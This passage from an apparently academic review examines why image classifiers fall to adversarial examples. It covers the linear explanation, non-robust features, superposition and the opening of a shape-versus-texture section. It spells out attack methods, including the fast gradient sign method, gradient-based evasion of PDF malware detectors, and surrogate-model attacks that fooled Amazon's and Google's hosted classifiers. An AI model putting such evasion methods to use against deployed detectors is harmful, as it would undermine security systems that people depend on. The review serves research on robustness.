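c × (size of r) + (error of f on x + r, counting l as the correct label)

for different values of c. The first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the image towards the wrong label. The procedure resembles training with the roles reversed, because the weights stay fixed while the pixels change.

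"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that small, deliberately chosen changes caused misclassification for every image tested. AlexNet labeled a series of photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Random changes do far less damage. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of images right after random noise had made them hardly readable, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

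In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded from such results that these classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label. They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of façades that looks real only from the expected viewpoint. The reasoning is that if a network recognises a car by its wheels and windows, the label should stay the same while both are still plainly visible.

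The argument assumes that a wheel detector keeps responding as long as a person can see the wheel. But a detector inside a network is also a function of the pixels, so a well-chosen small change might stop it from responding. The network would then have a feature that tracks wheels in ordinary photographs but fails on altered ones, much like one of Boge's functional concept proxies. Deciding between the accounts requires knowing what the small changes act on.

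### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered densely through the input space, as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation that needs no complicated boundary. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, and adding a change η to the image changes the score by w·η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the most effective attack moves each one by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then changes by

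ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If a linear score gives each value a weight of size 0.01, and each value changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04. The two changes are equally hard to see, but the first has nearly 400 times the effect.

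Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from units that behave linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same attack to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method uses a single step,

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the network's error and ∇ₓJ lists how fast the error grows as each input value increases. With ε = 0.007, one such step made the network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. A deep network then mislabelled 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

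They also moved an image steadily along the attack direction and recorded the network's scores. The network gave wrong labels over long, continuous stretches, which fits the linear explanation better than the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption more directly. A network of rectified units is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and the paper's method finds every point where a line through the input space passes from one region to the next. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, and attack directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. The network is therefore not strictly linear around the image. The explanation's arithmetic can still be roughly right if the slope keeps a similar direction from one region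 to the next, because many small effects would still add up.

### Attacks on shallow classifiers

If the linear explanation is even partly correct, depth should not be necessary for the weakness. Szegedy and colleagues had already included linear classifiers in their tests on MNIST. They measured how large a change had to be, on average, to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to zero:

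| Model | Error on test images | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The networks with hidden layers were about as easy to fool as the best linear classifier, and much more accurate on ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues found an even clearer example of a linear model that is easy to fool. Their logistic regression, which told 3s from 7s, had an error rate that rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack.

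In a talk in November 2014, Shalizi asked what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers and suggested that someone try the experiment on a support vector machine. According to Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"*, a listener, David Choi, suggested that the effect might be generic in very high-dimensional spaces, where most of a region's volume lies close to its surface. The outer 1% of a ball's radius contains 3% of its volume in three dimensions and 98% in 400 dimensions. Most points in such a space could therefore be close to some boundary, regardless of the type of classifier.

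Security researchers had in fact already attacked support vector machines. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper first presented in 2013, considered someone who wants to get a malicious file past a detector. The detector computes a score g(x) and raises an alarm if the score is positive. The attacker lowers the score by gradient descent while keeping the file within a fixed distance of the original. For a kernel machine, the gradient is

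∇g(x) = α₁∇K(x, x₁) + α₂∇K(x, x₂) + ... + αₙ∇K(x, xₙ)

With a Gaussian kernel, following the gradient downhill moves the file away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby harmless ones. Far from all the stored examples, the gradient is almost zero and the search can stall, so Biggio and colleagues added a term that draws the file towards known harmless ones.

They applied the attack to linear classifiers, kernel machines and networks with one hidden layer, using handwritten digits and PDF files that might contain malware, and concluded that an attacker could easily evade such detectors. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that an attacker who does not know the detector's scoring function can train a substitute on other data and attack that instead. These experiments show that gradient attacks work on kernel machines, which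 partly answers Shalizi's question. The answer is only partial because an altered PDF file only has to keep working, whereas an adversarial photograph has to look the same to a person.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, studied whether adversarial examples made for one type of model fool another. They trained a deep network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST. The support vector machine mislabelled 91.43% of the images altered to fool the logistic regression, and the decision tree mislabelled 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest to fool with examples made for other models, mislabelling between 0.82% and 38.27% of them. They also attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how either worked. For each classifier, they used 800 queries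 to train a logistic regression to imitate it. Images made to fool these imitations fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time.

Transfer is easy to explain when both models are linear. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different sets of 3s and 7s. They learned similar weights, so a change aligned with one set of weights is also aligned with the other. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks might share adversarial examples because they too resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. They tested this with images that fooled a deep network. When a linear classifier also got an image wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a shallow model built from Gaussian templates when it too was wrong.

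The Gaussian model's errors were also less misleading. It mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary images. The deep network confidently classified 98.35% of random noise images as digits, compared with 59.8% for a linear classifier and none for the Gaussian model. So a template-based classifier can be less confident in its errors than a deep network, although Goodfellow and colleagues note that such models generalise poorly.

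Tiny changes to an image can fool a logistic regression on raw pixels much as they fool a deep network, even though the regression has no hidden layers in which to learn intermediate concepts. A deep network's vulnerability to such changes is therefore no evidence about whether its hidden layers contain intermediate concepts. The patterns in the changes are more informative.

### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

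Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples work by altering patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some positive number ρ,

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ

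It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

average of the smallest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ

for some positive γ. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ = 0. In other words, it predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small change can make it point the other way.

An invented example shows how a non-robust feature could exist. Suppose that pictures of cars are brighter than average by 0.002 in each of their 150,528 values, and all other pictures are darker by 0.002. Each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single value is almost useless for recognizing cars. But the total brightness of a picture is about 301 above or below average, with a standard deviation of only about 97, so it identifies cars correctly 99.9% of the time. Shifting every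 value by 0.004 in the opposite direction, about one step in an ordinary digital image, makes the feature wrong 99.9% of the time. Nobody could see the pattern or the attack. Real pixels do not vary independently, and real non-robust features are more complicated than total brightness.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain features like this. They took the training images of CIFAR-10 and did the following:

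1. They picked a new label for each image.
2. They altered the image slightly so that an ordinary trained network gave it the new label.
3. They stored the altered image with the new label, so that a person would think almost every image was mislabelled.
4. They trained a second network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

In one version they chose the new labels at random, so what a person could see in a picture was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, they replaced each class label with a fixed different one. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then get every test image wrong. For example, if every dog were labeled "frog", it would call all dogs frogs.

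| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second network had seen correctly labelled training images only by accident, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class. Even if the second network merely copied the first, as Ba and Caruana's student networks copied their teachers, it could learn from the first only through the changes to the pixels, and these were enough for it to label new photographs.

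This also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed new labels. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

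### Attacks that exploit a single model

Preetum Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 that some adversarial examples are just bugs, which don't exploit patterns useful for classifying ordinary images. Nakkiran made images that fooled one network but not other networks trained the same way. A new network trained on these images, with their apparently wrong labels, did not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim only that non-robust features are one source of the weakness, and that a network will remain vulnerable as long as it uses them.

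The open question was how common each kind is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 and developed a way to measure the mix of the two kinds. To make examples of Nakkiran's kind, they changed an image so that the network under attack gave a chosen wrong label, while other networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights still gave the right one.

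| Training images | Random new labels | Fixed new label for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Examples that do not transfer | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The figures are accuracies on ordinary test images. The non-transferring examples taught a new network almost nothing, since guessing gives 10%.

The two kinds also differ in how fragile they are. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of the examples that did not transfer went back to the original image's label. A pattern that belongs to the data should survive a slight rotation, as a real picture of the class would, but there is no reason to expect the same of a flaw at one particular spot in a boundary.

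To measure the mixture, they gave each adversarial example a score based on four siblings of the network under attack:

score = (difference between the siblings' answers to the original and altered images) / (average difference between their answers to two ordinary images with those two labels)

The answers are lists of probabilities, averaged over the siblings. A score of 1 means the change affects the siblings as much as replacing the image with a real one from the other class. A score near 0 means their answers hardly change, so the attack relies on something specific to one network. Crawford and colleagues call examples with scores near 0 adversarial bugs.

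They then attacked an ordinary network at several strengths. A strength of 1/255 allows each value in the image to change by one step.

| | Strength 1/255 | Strength 3/255 | Strength 5/255 | Strength 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attacks scoring below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attacks scoring below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
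| Attacks scoring below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

The last three rows include only successful attacks. At the weakest setting, about half of them barely affected the siblings. At 8/255, a strength that researchers often use, nearly all of them had more than a slight effect. Small perturbations can therefore exploit the bugs, but an attack that is allowed larger ones tends to alter features that the networks share. This makes sense if those features influence the scores most, because the attack follows the direction in which the scores change fastest.

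Two further experiments suggest that the weaknesses have separate causes. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to find weights that can change slightly without increasing the error much, cut the share of successful attacks with scores below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2% at an attack strength of 1/255. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013 per value. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels, raised that average to 0.051 and also gave some protection against the bugs.

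Crawford and colleagues also repeated another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had made a training set intended to contain mainly robust features. They had changed each image until it produced nearly the same final-layer activity as a chosen training image in a network with adversarial training. In the repeat, ordinary training on the new images gave a network with 42.2% accuracy under attacks of strength 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a normal network. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network with adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 affected the siblings too, so the network seemed to have learned non-robust features again from images meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a network's features depend on how it processes its input as well as on the data.

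Their score rests on the assumption that sibling networks use the same features. If one network had learned a real property of the data that its siblings missed, the score would classify an attack exploiting that property as a bug. Crawford and colleagues also expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum, and they tested only convolutional networks on small images of objects and house numbers. The relabelling experiment makes the distinction more convincing because it does not depend on the score. In that experiment, examples chosen because they did not transfer were also useless for training.

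### Other learning methods and medical images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that Ilyas and colleagues had used only one way of learning, training on labelled images. They added three methods that need no labels, which teach a network to produce similar internal activity for two altered copies of the same picture, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's features and compared its accuracy with the accuracy they got from ordinary images.

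On CIFAR-10, images that contained mainly robust features gave at least 0.791 of the normal accuracy with all four learning methods. Images that contained mainly non-robust features did well with the method that used labels, but gave only 0.307 of the normal accuracy with the worst of the other three. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method.

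Their test is demanding, though. In images with non-robust features, the visible content has nothing to do with the label and the useful pattern is very faint. Nothing in training without labels favours preserving a faint pattern, however well it predicts the label. The results still show that non-robust features are much less reusable than the features people recognise. This matters because reuse across tasks was some of the best evidence that networks learn anything like concepts.

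Non-robust features appear in medical images as well as everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment with random labels on five medical tasks, using images that included tissue slides, X-rays and scans. Networks that could learn only from non-robust features beat guessing on all five. Their accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

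They then used adversarial training to discourage networks from relying on these features, and tested both kinds of network on clean images and on images with blurring, noise, changed contrast and similar defects:

| Task and images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, with defects | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
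| Retinal scans, with defects | 27.72% | 60.90% |

On clean images, the extra features added 10 to 12 points in these two tasks. On images with defects, the network that relied on these features did far worse, except on pneumonia. The defects were artificial and the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a hospital. The results fit the view that these features are real regularities in images made under particular conditions and stop being useful when those conditions change.

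### Artefacts or properties that people miss

If a pattern helps a network classify new images accurately, it is more than chance, but it may not belong to the objects in the pictures. The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes this point in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) by adding artefacts to the usual categories of signal and noise. An artefact is a regular pattern produced by the way an instrument or method processes its input. For example, the streaks and circles of a lens flare carry accurate information about where the light in a scene comes from, but the camera produces them.

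Buckner writes that one forest on a cycling route in Germany reliably gave him a visual migraine on sunny days, probably because of the light flickering through the trees. The jagged pattern he saw was a perfect sign of being in that forest, but no one would call it a feature of the forest.

Non-robust features might be artefacts of this kind, produced by the way a network's layers process the statistics of images. But a pattern is not an artefact just because people fail to notice it. Some birds have four types of colour receptor and can distinguish feathers that look equally dull to people. The extra colours could be essential for explaining how a bird chooses a mate. Buckner suggests that networks may similarly detect properties that matter in fields such as protein folding, where human intuition is unreliable.

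Buckner connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about prediction. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue", yet people predict only that future emeralds will be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice properties useful to their ancestors. A network lacks that history, so its features may differ from human ones without being any less suitable for prediction.

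Two of Buckner's proposals for identifying artefacts are relevant to the experiments above. One is to apply many different methods to the same data and trust the patterns that keep appearing. By this standard, agreement between Crawford and colleagues' sibling networks is weak evidence that a pattern is not an artefact, since networks with the same design could share an artefact of that design. Transfer between different designs is better evidence, and the poor transfer between learning methods counts against the patterns. The other proposal is to change the feature in the world and observe the effect. If changing a protein's structure according to a network's feature altered how the protein folded, the feature would be unlikely to be an artefact. Attacks on images do not meet this standard because they change only the picture, not the object in it.

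Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact may depend on the purpose, since a film director might want lens flares in a scene. An artefact could pass three of the four tests for an intermediate concept, since training could produce it, several answers could depend on it, and changing it could alter the output. It might fail only the remaining test, which requires it to track a recurring property of the world.

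### Which account each kind of attack favours

Adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained the same way favour the decision-surface account. The label at those points depends on exactly where one training run happened to place the boundary, and the altered image contains nothing that another network could learn from. These examples show that at least some of the decision surface does not follow from meaningful features. A network with many part detectors could still be fooled this way, because training constrains its outputs only on images like those in the training set.

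Attacks that transfer between networks and can be used to train a new one are evidence that the original network uses real regularities in the data. But Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the image as a feature, including the whole score of a logistic regression on raw pixels. A logistic regression and a support vector machine can therefore share a non-robust feature even though neither computes any intermediate step. The relabelling experiment supports the claim that training finds predictive patterns, but it does not show whether a deep network combines them into further features or reuses them for several labels.

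Researchers could use an attack to help answer that question by tracing its effects through the layers. Suppose a small change to a picture of a dog makes the network label it "car". If the change first activates the detectors for wheels and windows, and suppressing those detectors restores the label "dog", the attack works through learned parts. If the part detectors hardly respond, the attack bypasses them. The outcome would also depend on how the network stores its features, because with superposition a change aimed at one feature can disturb others that overlap with it.

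## Adversarial examples explained by overlapping internal features

A network could contain a good wheel detector and still be easy to fool if its direction for "wheel" overlapped with its directions for hundreds of other features. An attacker could then switch the wheel detector on by slightly changing many unrelated features. Someone who saw only the inputs and labels could not distinguish this failure from one caused by a badly placed decision boundary.

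The overlap comes from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed how it can arise in training. A layer with n units has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If most features are absent from most inputs, they rarely interfere with one another, so storing more of them can be worth some overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

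### What a detector measures when directions overlap

Suppose a layer's activity h is a sum of feature directions v₁, v₂, ..., each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature. A later unit that looks for feature j measures

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference, the activations of the other features weighted by their overlap with feature j. If all the directions are perpendicular, the overlaps are zero and the interference disappears.

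In a regular pentagon, the overlap is 0.31 between neighbouring directions and −0.81 between non-neighbouring ones. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the detectors for its two neighbours measure 0.31 although their features are absent. A unit that outputs zero below a threshold can remove such small false readings on ordinary inputs, which contain few features at once. But as Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their contributions together exceed the threshold. The false activations then enter the next layer, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

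### Five directions in a plane

Take a task with five classes and one input for each, where the correct answer is the class with the largest input. The network multiplies each input by its direction in the pentagon, adds the results to get a point h in the plane, and scores each class by vⱼ · h. Suppose an attacker wants to turn class A, at 0 degrees, into class B, at 72 degrees. Raising input i by 1 changes B's score minus A's score by

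vᵢ · (v_B − v_A)

The most effective change of a given total size alters each input in proportion to this number. The last two columns of the table show an input before and after an attack that uses 0.21 times these values:

| Input | Direction | Best change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | −0.69 | 1 | 0.855 |
| B | 72° | +0.69 | 0 | 0.145 |
| C | 144° | +1.12 | 0 | 0.235 |
| D | 216° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
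| E | 288° | −1.12 | 0 | −0.235 |

After the attack, the network scores A at 0.64 and B at 0.67, so it classifies the input as B, even though the input still contains nearly six times as much evidence for A. The attack changes C and E the most, although they have nothing to do with either class. Raising C moves the point towards B because C's direction is closer to B's than to A's. Lowering E also moves the point towards B.

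An attacker who could change only A and B would have to make B larger than A, which would also change the correct answer. The same is true if the network has five dimensions and perpendicular directions, because C, D and E then don't affect the comparison. So in this example the adversarial attack exists only because the directions overlap.

This could explain why adversarial changes to photographs look like noise. The change from A to B consists mostly of C and E, so someone inspecting it could easily miss that the angles between the directions determine every part of it.

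### Predicting attacks on a synthetic task

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained networks on larger versions of this task. Each class had one or more inputs, the correct answer was the class with the largest total, and the network had to pass the inputs through fewer dimensions than there were classes. Because the correct answer depended only on these totals, they could recalculate it after each attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

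They compared the attacks that a gradient search found with those the formula predicted. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, against about zero for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gradient search should find the predicted direction whether or not features overlap. The main version of the network consists of two linear steps, which together make an ordinary linear classifier, and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two of its scores. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the weakness.

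The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

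They also used the task to study why attacks transfer. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. To make networks more or less alike, they changed which inputs tended to occur together in the training data:

| Training data | Similarity of overlaps between networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent | 0.18 | 5% |
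| Inputs linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes arranged in a cycle, with neighbours often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarities are for six classes in two dimensions. Networks tend to represent features that often occur together in directions that interfere less, so strong correlations in the data leave few possible arrangements. This could explain both of Crawford and colleagues' kinds of adversarial example. An attack would fool sibling networks if it exploited overlaps that the data had fixed, and only one network if it exploited overlaps that depended on the random starting weights.

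### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers, mainly vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final layer. The final layer's weights give a direction for each class. For each successful attack, they measured how much the pixel changes shifted each class's score and compared these shifts with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between these directions. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the agreement. One attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

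The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with the predicted pattern | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation rises with the overlap, as the account predicts. Some of that rise is probably built into the geometry, because a plane has few ways to move from "truck" to "car", and all of them change the other scores in much the same pattern.

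The last row is a problem for the account. On the synthetic task, attacks disappeared once there were as many dimensions as classes, but here a transformer with ten dimensions for ten classes was right only 13.8% of the time under attack. The attacks overturned about 80% of the correct answers with two dimensions and about 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to reject the idea that a narrow layer makes a network worse at everything, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. But the figures show that overlap between classes in the final layers is not the main reason these transformers are easy to fool. Overlap in earlier layers might be the main reason, but these tests did not measure it.

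The predicted pattern can also appear without an artificially narrow layer. In transformers that had no such layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced from 29 to 6 the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in activity, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation measures what successful attacks look like, not how often attacks succeed.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

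Gorton and Lewis go further than Stevinson and colleagues and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features after passing them through 20 units. To increase superposition, they made the features rarer in the training data, which leads a network to store more of them. The networks became easier to attack as they stored more features per dimension, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In a similar experiment, Elhage and colleagues had found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

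Gorton and Lewis also tried the reverse, using adversarial training to make the networks more robust. Networks trained this way stored fewer features. In one comparison, the average overlap between features in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

Making features rarer changes both the data and the amount of superposition, so the first experiment does not fully isolate the effect of superposition. But Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network harder to attack, because more of its units are switched off.

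They could not change superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition. They used versions of ResNet18, trained on ImageNet, that had undergone adversarial training of different strengths. For a given number of active features, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately. This would be expected if those versions stored fewer overlapping features, but adversarial training might also make a network's activity easier to reconstruct for some other reason.

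In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features. Images altered by a strong, many-step attack activated 351, about 2.8 times as many, which fits the idea that attacks work through large numbers of features. Images altered by a weaker, single-step attack activated only 128.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many features a layer effectively uses:

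F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity. If four features have equal shares, F is 4, and if one feature accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1. Adversarial training reduced F by up to 60% when the task had ten classes but increased it by up to 100% when it had two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and increased up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without spare capacity has to drop some.

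Their measure depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features, and they recommend it for comparisons rather than absolute counts. Even so, the result contradicts the simple prediction that a more robust network must have less superposition. Supporters of the theory could reply that the arrangement of the features matters more than their number. Gorton and Lewis found that their adversarially trained networks were often more robust than the amount of superposition would suggest. If arrangement is the explanation, researchers cannot test the theory by counting features and would need to measure which ones overlap.

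### How overlap relates to non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to faint patterns in the data that do predict the label, while the superposition account attributes them to how a network stores its features. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in a network that stored it perpendicular to the directions that decide the label, and fragile in one where it overlapped with them. On their synthetic task, networks with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples, so the task alone did not make the narrow networks fragile.

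The two explanations can also work together. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained a small network to reconstruct 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak features, which would leave less to store in superposition. However, the experiment's design made this outcome very likely. The attacks had a total size of about 1 and no weak feature exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could overwhelm any of them.

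The experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on altered images with random new labels is compatible with both explanations. Gorton and Lewis argue that even if attacks work through unrelated features, the changes still encode combinations of useful features, which a second network could learn. The pentagon shows how this could work. The attack from A to B mostly alters C and E. But averaged over attacks that start from each of the other four classes, the change that produces B is proportional to each input's overlap with B, which is 1 for B itself, 0.31 for A and C, and −0.81 for D and E. The original network uses those weights to score B, so a second network that learned them would classify ordinary inputs just as well.

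Overlapping features in real networks can be related. Stevinson and colleagues found that the direction for "cat" tended to be near the one for "dog". In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words in internet texts and found that features with related meanings formed clusters. Attacks on such networks may therefore exploit real similarities between classes as well as accidental overlaps.

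### What would count against the account

Superposition is not necessary for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues easily fooled a logistic regression, which has only one score and therefore no second feature direction to overlap with. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, and suggest that it may matter most in networks with little spare capacity. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

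Most of the direct evidence also concerns directions for whole classes, which are the network's outputs, rather than for intermediate concepts such as "wheel". In a preliminary test of intermediate features, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activity of one layer in a large vision transformer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Attacked images that the network had misclassified stayed misclassified at least 98% of the time after replacement in each of three earlier layers, and 89% of the time after replacement in the last layer tested. If the attacks had depended on activity that the autoencoder's features could not represent, the replacement should have undone them. But the autoencoder had 49,152 directions for 768 dimensions, so it could probably represent much activity unrelated to the network's own features.

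A more direct test would reduce the overlap between features in the middle layers of a real classifier without removing the features. If the classifier remained just as easy to fool, superposition could not be a major cause of its vulnerability. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that language models kept their performance on a specific task when training forced their features to be nearly perpendicular, which may be a first step toward such a test. It leaves open whether this training also makes the models harder to attack.

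Another test is whether attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues adapted a transformer pretrained on millions of images to CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was close to 100%, and the arrangement of the class directions varied randomly between training runs. If overlaps between classes explain transfer, attacks should rarely transfer between the networks from these runs. If they transferred as well as usual, something else would have to explain it, perhaps features that the networks share in earlier layers.

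## Mistakes on ordinary images

Classifiers mislabel many images that nobody designed to fool them, such as unusual photographs, sketches and blurred pictures, whereas adversarial examples have to be searched for. These ordinary mistakes provide evidence that accuracy alone does not, because two systems with equal accuracy can fail on different images. If one classifier mislabels white cats and another mislabels cats on sofas, both might score 95% while evidently using different features. Some researchers build images in which two cues suggest different labels and test which one determines a network's answer. Others compare networks' answers with each other and with people's, one image at a time.

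### Shape against texture

If networks assemble edges into parts and parts into objects, as LeCun and colleagues suggested in 2015, an object's shape should affect their classifications more than its texture does. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

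They made 1,280 of these images from 16 everyday categories and gave them to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on a category. Some answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues left those out and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
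| AlexNet | 42.9% |
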